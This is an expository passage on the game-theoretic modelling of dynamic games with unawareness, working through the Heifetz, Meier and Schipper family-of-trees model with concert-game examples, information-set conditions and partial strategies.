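# Normal-form representations of dynamic games with unawareness

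## What unawareness is, and why deleting the unknown move does not model it

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its standard models assume that every player knows all the moves that anyone could make. A player may not know which cards her opponent holds or what he just did, but she knows the possibilities. Dynamic games with unawareness, which unfold over time, drop this assumption. Some players do not conceive of all the moves that they or others can make, but they may discover new ones during play, sometimes because an opponent decides to tell them.

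In *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (2009), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper represented dynamic games with unawareness by a family of game trees, some richer than others, and derived from it a family of payoff tables called the generalized normal form. The model first appeared in print in the 2013 journal version. Both representations build on ordinary game theory, and "unawareness" has a narrower meaning in them than in everyday speech.

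### Tools from ordinary game theory

A game tree is a diagram of everything that can happen in a game. Each node is a point where a player moves, each branch is an action, and each path ends in payoffs, numbers that measure how much the players like that ending. Suppose Rowena picks a concert, Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S), and then Colin picks one too. The tree has one node for Rowena, two for Colin and four endings.

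An information set is the set of nodes a player considers possible when she moves. If Colin sees where Rowena went, each of his nodes is a separate information set. If he does not see it, both nodes lie in a single information set, and he must choose the same action at both. A strategy specifies an action for each of a player's information sets, including those that play may never reach. Colin has four strategies if he sees her choice ("B after B, S after S" is one) and two if he does not.

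The normal form represents the game tree as a table, with one player's strategies as rows and the other's as columns. In the table below, Rowena and Colin each choose without knowing the other's choice. They want to be together but prefer different music. Rowena's payoff is listed first.

| | Colin: B | Colin: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Rowena: S** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. The glossary entry *Battle of the Sexes* uses a boxing match and an opera instead of the concerts.

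A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what she believes the others will do. If Rowena thinks Colin will go to B with probability p, then B is worth 3p to her and S is worth 1 − p, so B is a best reply whenever p is at least 1/4.

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. It weakly dominates the other if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. If Rowena had a third option, a concert where she would sit alone for a payoff of 0, B would weakly dominate it, because going to B gives her 3 or 0. Tossing a coin between B and S would strictly dominate the concert, because her average payoff would be 1.5 if Colin is at B and 0.5 if he is at S.

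A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others, where the others in turn play best replies to beliefs of the same kind. Every strategy in the two-concert table is rationalizable. Rowena can go to S because she expects Colin there, and he can go there because he expects her. She can also go to B while he goes to S, each expecting to meet the other, and both get nothing. A Nash equilibrium requires that nobody could gain by switching strategy while the others keep to theirs, which rules out this last pair of strategies. The table has three Nash equilibria: both at B, both at S, and a mixed one in which Rowena goes to B with probability 3/4 and Colin with probability 1/4.

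Forward induction is a way of forming beliefs during play. Schipper (2014) explains in *Unawareness* that backward induction assumes players will be rational from now on, while forward induction also assumes, if possible, that they have been rational so far. If Rowena turns down a sure payoff of 2 to play the two-concert game, she cannot be planning to go to S, where she could get at most 1, so Colin should expect her at B.

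### Unawareness, uncertainty and probability zero

Schipper defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and distinguishes it from risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a decision-maker can list the relevant contingencies and assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, she can still list them but struggles to assign the probabilities. Under unawareness, her list leaves out some relevant contingencies because she has not conceived of them.

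A person can be uncertain about one thing and unaware of another at the same time. In an example that Schipper takes from earlier work with Heifetz and Meier, a firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off that but doesn't know whether it will come, and he has never thought of a possible innovation that would add $20. A potential buyer is uncertain about the innovation and has never thought of the lawsuit. News from the court would end the owner's uncertainty about the lawsuit, but he would still be unaware of the innovation.

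The difference matters for the mathematics, because the usual model of knowledge has no room for unawareness at all. That model starts from a set of states of the world, call it Ω. An event E is a subset of Ω, and K(E) is the event that the agent knows E. Now add U(E), the event that she is unaware of E, and ask four modest things of it:

- If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
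- She never knows that she is unaware of a specific event E, so K(U(E)) is empty.
- If she is unaware of E, she is unaware of being unaware of it.
- She always knows Ω, the trivial event that one of the states obtains.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed in 1998 that these conditions together imply that she is unaware of nothing. Suppose she is unaware of E. By the third condition she is unaware of U(E), and then by the first she does not know that she does not know U(E). But by the second she fails to know U(E) in every state, so the event that she does not know U(E) is Ω. Therefore she does not know Ω, which contradicts the fourth condition. Hence U(E) is empty for every E. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper avoided this result by using several state spaces, some more expressive than others, and they applied the same idea to games with a family of game trees.

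Replacing unawareness with probability zero can change what a rational player does, as Heifetz and colleagues showed in their October 2009 revision. This simpler repair keeps one complete list and has the unaware player give probability zero to whatever she has not thought of. In their example, a decision-maker must choose policy 0 or policy 1. The right policy is 0 in one state of nature and 1 in the other, and she loses 1 from a mismatch. An expert who sees the state recommends "0" or "1". He also loses 1 from a mismatch, and a further 10 if his recommendation is false.

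Suppose the decision-maker is unaware of the second state. She chooses policy 0 whatever the expert says. If he says "1", she can only conclude that he has irrationally lost 10 by lying, since policy 1 is not better in any state she can conceive of. Now suppose she is aware of the second state but gives it probability zero. The recommendation "1" contradicts her expectations, so she looks for the explanation that makes the expert most rational. She concludes that the state must be the second, because there he loses at most 1 by honestly saying "1" and at least 10 by falsely saying "0". She therefore switches to policy 1.

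Heifetz and colleagues concede that both responses have a logic, since the first preserves her belief in the only state she can conceive of and the second preserves her belief that the expert is rational. They object to using the second as a model of unawareness because a truly unaware person, once surprised, has no reason to think of exactly the state the modeller had in mind. She might instead think of one in which the expert is honest but wants the opposite of what she wants, and then she would stay with policy 0.

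Harsanyi introduced a related device in 1967, when he turned games with asymmetric information into games with an opening chance move. Heifetz and colleagues find that if such a move is used to choose which description of the game is true, the result is no longer a standard game. Suppose a player has actions a, b and c but thinks she has only a and b. If her information set contains only the node she has in mind, it omits the node where she actually is. If it contains both nodes, it groups nodes with different actions. Standard theory allows neither. Another problem is that she starts out certain of one outcome of the chance move and may later become certain of another, even when nothing in the course of play contradicted the first.

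### The concert game when Colin needs a car

That leaves the simplest proposal, which is to delete from the tree any action a player has never heard of, since the player cannot choose it, and go on as before. Heifetz and colleagues open their paper by asking why one shouldn't do this, and they answer by comparing two games. The names Rowena (the row player) and Colin (the column player) come from a similar example in Schipper (2011), in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, a paper he was still revising in April 2026.

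Add a Mozart concert, M, to the other two:

| | Colin: B | Colin: S | Colin: M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **Rowena: S** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Rowena: M** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Colin loves Mozart. Going to M gives him 4 even when Rowena is elsewhere, more than he can ever get from B or S, so M strictly dominates both. Rowena's best reply is to go to M as well. If both know of M and can get there, they meet at M, and she gets 2.

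In the first version of the game, both players know of M, but it takes place in a distant town and Colin can reach it only in Rowena's car. She decides whether to give him the car, he sees her decision, and then they choose their concerts simultaneously. If she gives him the car, they play the game in the table above and she can count on a payoff of 2. If she keeps it, Colin can choose only B or S.

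If Rowena keeps the car, Colin can reason that she has given up a payoff of 2. She could get at most 1 by going to S and would get 0 by going to M without him, so keeping the car is rational only if she plans to go to B, where she can get 3. He therefore expects her at B and goes there too, since this gives him 1 instead of 0. Rowena can work this out beforehand, so she keeps the car to get 3 rather than 2, and both go to B. This is the only outcome that survives strong rationalizability, the form of rationalizability for dynamic games that incorporates forward induction.

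Nobody goes to M, and yet M settles the matter. Without it Colin would have no idea what Rowena had turned down.

### The concert game when Colin has never heard of M

In the second version, M is in town, so Colin doesn't need a car to get there, but he has never heard of M. Rowena has, and before they choose, she can tell him about it or keep silent. If she tells him, he goes to M, she follows, and the payoffs are 2 and 6, the same as when she handed over the car.

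If Rowena says nothing, however, Colin sees only the plain two-concert table, with no earlier move by her, because he cannot conceive of anything she might have told him. (In the formal model, his information set after her silence lies in a smaller tree that contains neither M nor the choice between telling and not telling.) He therefore cannot ask what she gave up by keeping quiet. The Rowena he imagines is choosing between Bach and Stravinsky, has never heard of M either, and might reasonably go to either concert. Nothing he knows determines how likely she is to go to B. If he thinks the probability is at least 3/4, B is a best reply for him. If he thinks it is lower, he should go to S.

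Rowena understands Colin's position, so she has to guess what he will do if she says nothing. Let p be the probability she gives to his going to B. If she stays silent and then chooses B, she expects 3p. Staying silent and choosing S is worth at most 1, and staying silent and choosing M is worth 0, so she would never choose either over the sure 2 from telling him. Silence is therefore better when 3p exceeds 2, which means p is above 2/3. Both 2009 versions of the paper print the threshold as 1/2, but at p = 1/2 silence is worth only 1.5. The error does not affect which strategies survive, because Rowena may hold beliefs on either side of the threshold.

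Rational players can therefore reach three outcomes. Rowena may keep silent and meet Colin at B, for payoffs of 3 and 1. She may tell him, and they meet at M for 2 and 6. Or she may keep silent and go to B while he goes to S, and both get 0. In the last case, she took a reasonable gamble given her belief, he chose sensibly in the only game he could see, and forward induction could not help them coordinate.

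Deleting M gives the wrong answer whether we delete it everywhere or only where Rowena has kept silent. The first deletion leaves the plain two-concert game, whose predictions exclude the meeting at M and include outcomes in which Rowena goes to S, although she would never settle for that when she could have had 2 by speaking. The second produces the game with the car, in which Colin knows exactly what is missing and draws his conclusion from it. Heifetz and colleagues make the general point that a player learns more from knowing that an action was available and nobody took it than from never having heard of it.

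Unawareness makes behaviour harder to predict than unavailability does in the concert game, but it can also make behaviour easier to predict. When Schipper keeps the game's structure but changes the payoffs, several of Colin's strategies survive if M is merely unavailable to him, and only one survives if he is unaware of it.

There are also cases in which deletion has nothing to work on. Feinberg (2020), in *Games with Unawareness*, describes two players, Alice and Bob, who both know every action in this table:

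| | Bob: b1 | Bob: b2 | Bob: b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: a1** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Alice: a2** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Alice: a3** | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

Its only Nash equilibrium is a2 with b1, which gives each player 2. But Alice wrongly believes that Bob is unaware of a3. In the table without a3, a1 with b2 is an equilibrium that gives both players 3, so she expects Bob to play b2 and plans to play a3 herself, for 4. Bob is aware of a3 and knows what she believes, so he anticipates her plan and plays b3. Alice's misjudgment of Bob is the only mistake, yet she gets 0 and he gets 1, less than either of them gets in any equilibrium of either table.

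### Shackle's complaint

The economist G. L. S. Shackle objected to game theory on this ground long before these models existed. In a 1972 passage quoted in Schipper (2021), *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, he complained that the theory assumes players know all the possibilities, so that surprise, the strongest weapon in the art of war, is "eliminated by the theoretical frame itself". Novelty is eliminated too, since each player resembles a superhuman chess player who "knows everything that can happen". Shackle's *Epistemics and Economics* (1992 edition) has a chapter titled "Game theory's exclusion of tactical surprise". He also held, in a remark reproduced in *The Kaleidic Economics of G.L.S. Shackle*, that probabilities make sense only for the items of a complete list. This is close to the reason probability zero is a poor stand-in for unawareness.

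Crooked Timber's *What's wrong with game theory* (2005) traces the same weakness to the idea of a strategy, arguing that chess, poker and auctions have rules that define what each player can do and when, but most of economic life does not.

Schipper responds to Shackle's charge by arguing that games with unawareness can represent novelty and surprise. He separates learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds possibilities she had never conceived of. Standard game theory handles learning. Colin makes a discovery when Rowena tells him about the Mozart concert: he adds the concert to his game and realizes that she could have kept quiet. Part of Shackle's objection survives, because the modeller still has to write down a complete tree before play begins, though the players no longer need to conceive of all of it.

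## A game as a family of trees: the Heifetz, Meier and Schipper model

The model starts from the complete tree that the modeller has to write down. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper cut smaller trees out of it, one for each way a player might picture the situation, and connect the trees through the players' information sets. The version of the concert game in which Colin has never heard of the Mozart concert, M, has only two trees, so it can illustrate each step.

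### The tree of physical moves and its subtrees

The model starts with a finite game tree of everything the players can physically do. Two or more players may move simultaneously at a decision node, and chance may also move. The tree does not yet specify what any player knows or has thought of, because information sets are added later.

In the concert game this tree, T, has three decision nodes. At the root, r, only Rowena is active. She either keeps silent about M, which leads to node v, or tells Colin about it, which leads to node w. At both v and w, Rowena and Colin choose concerts simultaneously. Rowena can choose B, S or M at either node. Colin can choose any of the three at w but only B or S at v, because there he has never heard of M. The tree therefore has six endings after silence and nine after telling.

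The next component is a family of subtrees of T, which includes T itself. A subtree contains some of T's nodes and is again a tree. If the nodes of T' are a subset of the nodes of T, then T' is less expressive than T, written T' ⪯ T. The ordering is partial because two trees may each contain a node that the other lacks. Heifetz and colleagues interpret one tree as the modeller's view of what is objectively feasible, and every other tree as the view of some player at some node.

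The concert game has one smaller tree, T'. It omits Rowena's opening choice, everything that follows telling, and her option of going to M after silence. This leaves the plain two-concert game, which consists of the node v and the four endings in which each player goes to B or S.

Every ending of a subtree must also be an ending of T, because otherwise a path could stop at a node that has no payoffs. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, add that the modeller may not remove a node from the middle of a path and keep the nodes on both sides of it. T' meets this condition because r, the node it leaves out, is at the top of T. If Colin had moved before r and T' included his move, T' would also have to include r, as a node where Rowena had only one action. When a subtree lacks some branches of a chance move, the modeller may rescale the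 remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Heifetz and colleagues do not require this, since they find it natural in some settings and unnatural in others.

The node v now appears in both trees, but the model treats the copy in T' as a separate node, v', because Rowena can go to M at v but is unaware of M at v'. In families with more trees, copying a node directly into a small tree must give the same result as copying it first into an intermediate tree and then into the small one.

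### Information sets that lie in a less expressive tree

Write hᵢ(n) for player i's information set when play is at node n. In an ordinary game this set always contains n. Here the whole set may lie in a less expressive tree, and then n is not in it. These are the information sets of the concert game:

| Where play is | Rowena's information set | Colin's information set |
|---|---|---|
| r, in T | {r} | (does not move) |
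| v, in T (after silence) | {v} | {v'} |
| w, in T (after telling) | {w} | {w} |
| v', in T' | {v'} | {v'} |

Colin's entry for v shows the only unawareness in this game, since play is in T but his information set is in T'. At w his information set contains w, so he is aware of all of T. Rowena has four information sets and Colin has two, because his is the same at v and v'. Rowena's information set {v'} belongs to a version of her that exists only in Colin's mind.

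An information set therefore shows what a player considers possible and, through the tree in which it lies, what she is aware of. Foo and Schipper see this as an advantage over other frameworks, because one can interpret the information set as the player's state of mind. The modeller does not need a separate function that lists what the player is aware of at each node.

The information sets also connect the trees. T ↣ T' means that some player, at some node of T, has an information set in T'. The T-partial game consists of T and every tree that can be reached from T by following these arrows, with their information sets unchanged. These are all the trees that matter to a person who sees T. In the concert game, the T-partial game is the whole game, because Colin's information set at v leads from T to T'. The T'-partial game is T' alone, because both players' information sets at nodes of T'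 lie in T'. This is the game as Colin sees it after Rowena's silence. Every T-partial game is a dynamic game with unawareness, so the same definitions apply to the modeller's game and to a player's view of it.

### Seven conditions on information sets

So far nothing prevents absurd information sets. Heifetz and colleagues impose seven conditions, listed here with Aᵢ(n) for the set of actions that player i has at n:

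| | Name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | Confinement | hᵢ(n) ⊆ T for some tree T |
| I1 | No delusion | If hᵢ(n) lies in the tree that contains n, then n ∈ hᵢ(n) |
| I2 | Introspection | If m ∈ hᵢ(n), then hᵢ(m) = hᵢ(n) |
| I3 | No foresight of discoveries, no expected forgetting | If m ∈ hᵢ(n) ⊆ T, and i moves at m and again at a later node k on a path in T, then hᵢ(k) ⊆ T |
| I4 | No imaginary actions | If m ∈ hᵢ(n), then Aᵢ(m) ⊆ Aᵢ(n) |
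| I5 | Distinct action names | If n and m are in the same tree and Aᵢ(n) = Aᵢ(m), then hᵢ(n) = hᵢ(m) |
| I6 | Perfect recall | If i takes action a at n on the way to a later move of hers at k, and m ∈ hᵢ(k), then some node j comes before m with hᵢ(j) = hᵢ(n), and i takes a at j on the way to m |

Without I0, Colin's information set could contain both w and v', in which case he would be unsure whether the game included a Mozart concert. He would then be uncertain about M rather than unaware of it, and a single larger tree could represent his uncertainty.

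I1 rules out mistakes that unawareness cannot explain. Without it, Rowena could tell Colin about M, arrive at w, and be certain that she was at v and had kept silent, even though she is aware of every move in the game.

I2 excludes information sets that a player could narrow down by examining her own state of mind. Suppose that at v Rowena considered both v and w possible, but at w she would be certain of being at w. At v she could notice that she is not certain of being at w and conclude that she is at v, so her information set there should not include w.

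I3 is the only condition that Heifetz and colleagues call essentially new. Suppose Colin has a second move, deciding at the interval whether to stay, and a poster for M hangs in the foyer. In T, his information set at the interval lies in T, because he has read the poster. I3 requires his information set at the interval in T' to lie in T'. When he sets out, he sees the whole evening in terms of T' and expects to see it the same way at the interval. He will turn out to be wrong, because he will read the poster. I3 restricts what he anticipates, but not what he will actually discover.

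If I3 failed, his information set at the interval of T' could lie in T. As he set out for the Bach concert, he would then foresee knowing about M an hour later, which would require him to conceive of M already. The information set could also lie in a tree without S. He would then expect to forget about the Stravinsky concert, and his present plan would depend on a later self who could not understand it. I3 also ensures that all the future moves a player anticipates lie in one tree, so Heifetz and colleagues can find her best plan by working backwards through that tree, as in an ordinary game.

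I4 is necessary because Colin chooses in the tree he sees, but his choice has to move play forward in T. If his tree contained a Brahms concert that did not exist and he chose it, T would have no branch for his move. The real node must therefore offer every action he sees, though it may also offer others. Together, I2 and I4 also imply that a player has the same actions at every node of an information set. If m and k are both in the set, then by I2 each lies in the information set at the other. By I4, Aᵢ(m) and Aᵢ(k) then contain each other, so they are equal.

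I5 is mostly about naming actions. Together with the rule that a player's action sets at two nodes of the same tree are either identical or disjoint, it ensures that actions at different information sets in that tree have different names. Rowena can tell v and w apart, so B after silence and B after telling are strictly two actions with two names, although tables usually print the same letter for both. If they shared a name, "Rowena chooses B" would not identify the information set at which she chose.

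I6 stops players from forgetting their own past. It prevents Rowena from having the information set {v, w}, where she would not know whether she had spoken. Foo and Schipper show that one can restate the condition in terms of a player's experience, which is the sequence of information sets she has passed through on the way to n and the action she took at each. This sequence must be the same for every node in hᵢ(n), even if those nodes are in another tree. Without perfect recall, some strategies are impossible to carry out. If Rowena tosses a coin to decide between "tell him, then go to M" and "keep silent, then go to B", and then forgets whether she spoke, she cannot follow either plan.

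Perfect recall also implies that no information set contains two nodes on the same path, so a player is never unsure whether she has already made her current move. Suppose an information set contained two such nodes, and let n be the first of its nodes on the path. By I6, some node before n has the same information set. By I1, this earlier node belongs to that set, which contradicts the choice of n as the first.

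### Excluding every misconception except unawareness

Conditions I0 to I6 permit errors much larger than overlooking a move. For example, Heifetz and colleagues model a decision-maker who invents a false state of nature to explain an expert's surprising recommendation. Her information set lies in a tree that contains the invented state. A player may also believe that her opponent will forget the history of play and imagine himself in a completely unrelated game.

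To study unawareness alone, they first require the trees to form a join-semilattice, which means that for any two trees, the family has a smallest tree that contains both. If one tree adds M to the two concerts and another adds a Ravel recital, some tree must include both additions. Otherwise a player who had heard of both would have no tree to represent what she knows. Foo and Schipper point out that the requirement also ensures an objective set of rules, since the most expressive tree contains all the others.

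The information sets must then satisfy the following conditions, where T₁ ⪯ T₂ ⪯ T₃:

| | Name | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| U0 | Confined awareness | If n ∈ T, then hᵢ(n) ⊆ T' for some T' ⪯ T |
| U1 | Generalized reflexivity | If n ∈ T₂, hᵢ(n) ⊆ T₁ and T₁ contains a copy of n, then the copy is in hᵢ(n) |
| U2 | Introspection | The same as I2 |
| U3 | Subtrees preserve awareness | If n ∈ T₂, n ∈ hᵢ(n) and T₁ contains a copy c of n, then c ∈ hᵢ(c) |
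| U4 | Subtrees preserve ignorance | If n ∈ T₃, hᵢ(n) ⊆ T₁ and T₂ contains a copy c of n, then hᵢ(c) = hᵢ(n) |
| U5 | Subtrees preserve knowledge | If n ∈ T₃, hᵢ(n) ⊆ T₂ and T₁ contains a copy c of n, then hᵢ(c) consists of the copies in T₁ of the nodes in hᵢ(n) |

U0 implies I0 and also requires that information sets never lead from one tree into a more expressive one, though they may lead into a less expressive one. Without this requirement, a player who had never thought of M could believe that somebody else was thinking about M.

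U1 extends I1 to players who see less than the whole tree. Such a player may miss moves, but she is not wrong about the moves she can conceive of. If Colin watches Rowena leave for the Bach concert, he must consider it possible that she has gone there, even if his tree leaves out other moves. But U1 applies only if his tree contains a copy of the node where he actually is. If he watches her leave for M, which is not in his tree, U1 allows him to be certain that she went to B. Perfect recall does not rule this out either, since a player can remember everything she experienced and still make up events to explain how she got where she is. Foo and Schipper close this gap with a stronger condition, nondelusion, which requires that the tree containing hᵢ(n) have a copy of n and that this copy be in hᵢ(n). They need it for their theorem on randomized strategies.

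U3, U4 and U5 prevent players from being wrong about each other's awareness or information for no reason. Rowena is aware of all of T at v, so by U3 she is aware of all of T' at v'. Without this condition, Colin could believe that she had never heard of Stravinsky. U4 applies if an observer's tree lies between T' and T and contains a copy of v. Colin's actual view is T', and the observer can conceive of everything in it, so the observer must attribute exactly this view to him. U5 is the counterpart of U3 for information. If Colin cannot tell two of Rowena's moves apart, he cannot tell them apart in a smaller tree that contains both. Otherwise less aware players would think him better informed than he is. U3 follows from U5 because if n is in hᵢ(n), the copy of n is among the copies that make up the information set in the smaller tree.

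The numbering comes from the static unawareness structures that the same three economists published in 2006. Those structures have a family of state spaces instead of a family of trees, and states instead of nodes. Each state has a counterpart in every less expressive space, and conditions similar to U0 to U5 govern which states a person considers possible. The static structures have no sequence of moves, so only the game model can represent how a player's awareness changes over time.

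### Why awareness can only grow

Suppose Colin moves at n and again at a later node k, with his information set at n in tree T₁ and his information set at k in tree T₂. Let m be any node he considers possible at k. By perfect recall, T₂ has a node before m where his information set is the same as it was at n, and so lies in T₁. By U0, an information set at a node of T₂ must lie in T₂ or in a less expressive tree. Therefore T₁ ⪯ T₂, so his later view contains everything in his earlier one.

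In the story with the poster, Colin sees T' when he sets out and T at the interval. The model permits this change, but it does not allow him to be aware of M at lunch and unaware of it by the evening. In the original concert game he moves only once on each path, so the result does not restrict him. His discovery there appears as the difference between his information sets at v and w.

The argument from U0 and I6 is the one Foo and Schipper cite from the 2013 article. In May 2009 Heifetz and colleagues connected growth with I3 instead, but the inequality they printed is reversed. As printed, it means that a player who starts out aware of all of T will later see T or something less expressive, which follows from U0 alone and does not depend on growth. With the inequality corrected, half of their argument works. In the future that a player pictures within tree T, her later view is no more expressive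 than T by U0 and no less expressive by growth, so it is T, as I3 requires. If unawareness is the only misconception, I3 therefore follows from introspection, perfect recall and U0, and it is an independent assumption only in the wider class of games.

### Beliefs about what others are aware of

The same diagram also shows what each player believes about the others' awareness. After Rowena has kept silent, the only node she considers possible is v. Colin's information set at v is {v'}, so she knows that he sees T'. Her own information set at v' is also {v'}, so she knows that he believes she is unaware of M. All higher orders of belief stay at v'.

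Colin's beliefs start from v'. He thinks that Rowena sees T' and that she thinks he sees it too. He is wrong about her, and he could not form the correct belief because he cannot represent what she knows and he does not.

This works for beliefs about beliefs at any depth. By U0, each step leads to the same tree or a less expressive one. Because there are finitely many trees, the steps must eventually stay in one tree, so a finite diagram represents an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. Heifetz and colleagues note that Feinberg instead defines unawareness through explicit, unbounded sequences of the players' views of one another.

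In an example from Schipper, each player is unaware of one of the other's actions. A principal decides whether to delegate a task to an agent. The principal is unaware of the agent's action m, and the agent is unaware of action z, which the principal can take after one of the agent's actions other than m. The model needs four trees: one with both actions, one with only z (the principal's view), one with only m (the agent's view) and one with neither.

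At the agent's node in the principal's tree, his information set lies in the tree with neither action. So the principal correctly believes that he is unaware of z. She also attributes to him a game without m, although m is his own action and he is aware of it. The agent likewise correctly believes that she is unaware of m, but mistakenly attributes to her a game without z. The partial game that starts from his tree contains that tree and the smallest one but not the principal's actual view, so he cannot reason about it.

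A player may also be uncertain about what another player is aware of. Suppose a newspaper advertises M, and Rowena does not know whether Colin has read it. Her information set contains one node where he has read it and one where he has not. His information set lies in a tree with M at the first node and in a tree without M at the second. Because Rowena is aware of M herself, she can assign probabilities to the two cases as she would with any other uncertainty.

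### Suspecting that something is missing

Colin is unaware of M and also unaware that he is missing anything. Often, however, people suspect that there is something they have not thought of but cannot tell what it is. This suspicion can change how they value the actions they know about and lead them to investigate.

In 2006, Halpern and Rêgo proposed modeling this with imaginary moves, placeholders for whatever the player might be missing. Heifetz and colleagues use this idea in an example with three trees. Player 1 first decides whether to raise player 2's suspicion. If he does not, her information set lies in the smallest tree, where she chooses between two actions and does not realize that he could have made her suspicious.

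If he does raise her suspicion, her information set lies in a second tree, and she can choose whether to investigate. If she does not, she again chooses between two actions, but now she knows that player 1 made her suspicious and could have refrained. She also knows that investigating might have given her "something" else to do, which her tree represents as an action with a payoff but no further description. If she investigates, her information set lies in a third tree, where two real actions replace this "something". She then realizes that player 1 raised her suspicion without being explicitly aware of these actions.

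The placeholder has to come after the decision to investigate, because I4 does not allow a player to imagine an action at her current move that she does not really have. I4 does not restrict the actions she imagines at later moves. Before she investigates, player 2 expects under I3 to stay in the tree with the placeholder, since she cannot foresee which actions she will find.

This example needs the wider class of games. The tree with "something" in it is not a subtree of the tree with the two real actions, because no real action is called "something". Her information set at a node in the tree of real actions therefore lies in a tree that is not less expressive, which violates U0.

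Placeholders can explain why a player would accept a lower payoff, or give up a safe one, to investigate. Schipper discusses a game, suggested by a reviewer, in which two players always receive the same payoff. Player B can end the game at once, which gives each player 4, or continue. If he continues, one of his actions gives 3 for certain, as far as he can see, and the others give 5 or 0 depending on what player A does. The action worth 3 is clearly worse than stopping, but it is the only one that can lead to a move of A's that B has never conceived of, so B will never discover that move if he suspects nothing.

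Now suppose B suspects he is missing something. His tree then has two placeholders at that point, "something" and "another thing", and both stand for A's single real move. With the payoffs Schipper gives them, B's only rationalizable course is to continue and take the action that had looked worse than stopping. He expects A to choose "something", so he discovers the real move.

The result depends on those payoffs, and the model includes no theory of where they come from. B has to value an outcome he cannot describe, and the modeller assumes the number, as game theorists do with all payoffs. B cannot infer from the number of placeholders how many real moves he will find. Schipper also leaves open how a player should experiment over many rounds to make discoveries, since the players in his model care only about the game they are currently playing.

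## Strategies that a player does not fully know she has

In an ordinary game, a player could write down her whole strategy before play begins and let somebody else carry it out. Colin could not do this in the concert game, because his instructions would have to cover what he does after hearing of a concert he doesn't yet know about. The model still gives him a strategy, defined almost as it is in an ordinary game, but this strategy is the modeller's description of Colin, and he may understand only part of it.

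### One action for each information set in every tree

A pure strategy, meaning one that involves no randomizing, specifies one action for each of a player's information sets in all the trees. Write sᵢ(h) for the action that player i's strategy sᵢ assigns to information set h. The number of strategies is the product of the numbers of actions:

| Information set | Rowena's actions | Colin's actions |
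|---|---|---|
| {r}, in T | silence, tell | (does not move) |
| {v}, in T | B, S, M | (has {v'} instead) |
| {w}, in T | B, S, M | B, S, M |
| {v'}, in T' | B, S | B, S |
| **Number of strategies** | 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

One of Rowena's strategies, with the actions in the order of the table, is silence–B–M–S. She keeps silent and goes to B, but she would have gone to M if she had told Colin about it. The Rowena in T' goes to S. Under the strategy M–B, Colin goes to M if he knows of it and to B if he doesn't.

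Many of the 36 strategies differ only in what Rowena would do at a node that her first move rules out. Heifetz and colleagues put strategies in the same "plan of action" if they lead to the same endings in every tree, whatever the other players do. Rowena has 12 such plans. If she keeps silent, only her choices at v and in T' matter, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 plans. Telling gives another 6.

When Colin's information set is {v'}, he conceives of a single decision, between B and S. The M in M–B is his choice when he is aware of the Mozart concert, and nobody could ask him about it at {v'} without telling him about the concert. Heifetz and colleagues therefore interpret a strategy as a list of answers to hypothetical questions, one for each information set, about what the player would do if those were the nodes she considered possible. The modeller supplies the answers as part of the description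 of the situation. Because a player may start out unaware of some of her information sets, Schipper does not regard the whole strategy as necessarily hers from the start.

Rowena is aware of all of T at r, so she can understand all four entries in her strategy. But she will never carry out the last one, because it is the choice of the Rowena whom Colin imagines after the real one stays silent. The real Rowena can go to B while the imagined one goes to S, as in silence–B–M–S. The last entry matters because Colin chooses his concert based on what he believes about the imagined Rowena.

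Discovery during play is another reason a player's strategy can differ from her plan. In the story with the poster, Colin sees T' when he sets out and T at the interval. His strategy has one entry for the interval in T' and another for the interval in T, where he has read about M. If the first is "stay" and the second is "leave", he sets out expecting to stay and then leaves. Heifetz and colleagues add that a player who has made one discovery may suspect that she will make another. They therefore prefer to read the entries for later information sets as her current beliefs about what she will do, which she can still reconsider.

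### Partial strategies

A T-partial strategy is the part of a strategy that concerns information sets in the T-partial game (T and the trees it leads to). In the concert game, T' leads to no other tree, so Rowena and Colin each have two T'-partial strategies, B and S. Each of Colin's is part of three of his full strategies, and each of Rowena's is part of 18 of hers. T leads to T', so the T-partial strategies are the full strategies.

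A player whose information set lies in tree T forms beliefs about the others' T-partial strategies. After Rowena's silence, Colin can have beliefs only about whether she will choose B or S. Rowena can assign probabilities to all six of his strategies, which include what he would have done at w.

This is why a T-partial strategy has to include entries for less expressive trees. To predict where Colin will go after her silence, Rowena needs to know what he does in T', since that is the tree he sees.

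### How a choice in one tree moves play in another

At node n, player i takes the action sᵢ(hᵢ(n)). In an ordinary game, this is the action her strategy specifies for the information set containing n. With unawareness, hᵢ(n) may lie in a less expressive tree, and the action her strategy specifies there is then her physical move at n.

Suppose Rowena keeps silent and Colin's strategy is M–B. Play is then at v, where Colin's information set is {v'}. His strategy assigns B to {v'}, so he also goes to B at v. Condition I4, no imaginary actions, guarantees that v has a branch for this move. Foo and Schipper point out that Colin cannot have consciously chosen B at v, because he is unaware of the tree that contains v. He consciously chose B at v', and this induced the move at v.

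A player's action can have consequences in the richer tree that she is unaware of. In Schipper's delegation example, the principal delegates in a tree that lacks the agent's action m, but in the full tree she has delegated to an agent who can take m.

### What a strategy profile reaches and what actually occurs

A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. If chance makes no moves, a profile traces one path through each tree, and these paths need not agree. Foo and Schipper therefore distinguish two ways in which a node can be consistent with a profile:

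- A profile *reaches* a node of tree T if the actions that the strategies specify at the nodes of T lead to it. It reaches an information set if it reaches one of its nodes.
- A node of the most expressive tree *occurs* if the path through that tree passes through it, and a node of a smaller tree occurs if it is a copy of one that does. An information set occurs if a player has it at a node that occurs, whether or not it contains that node.

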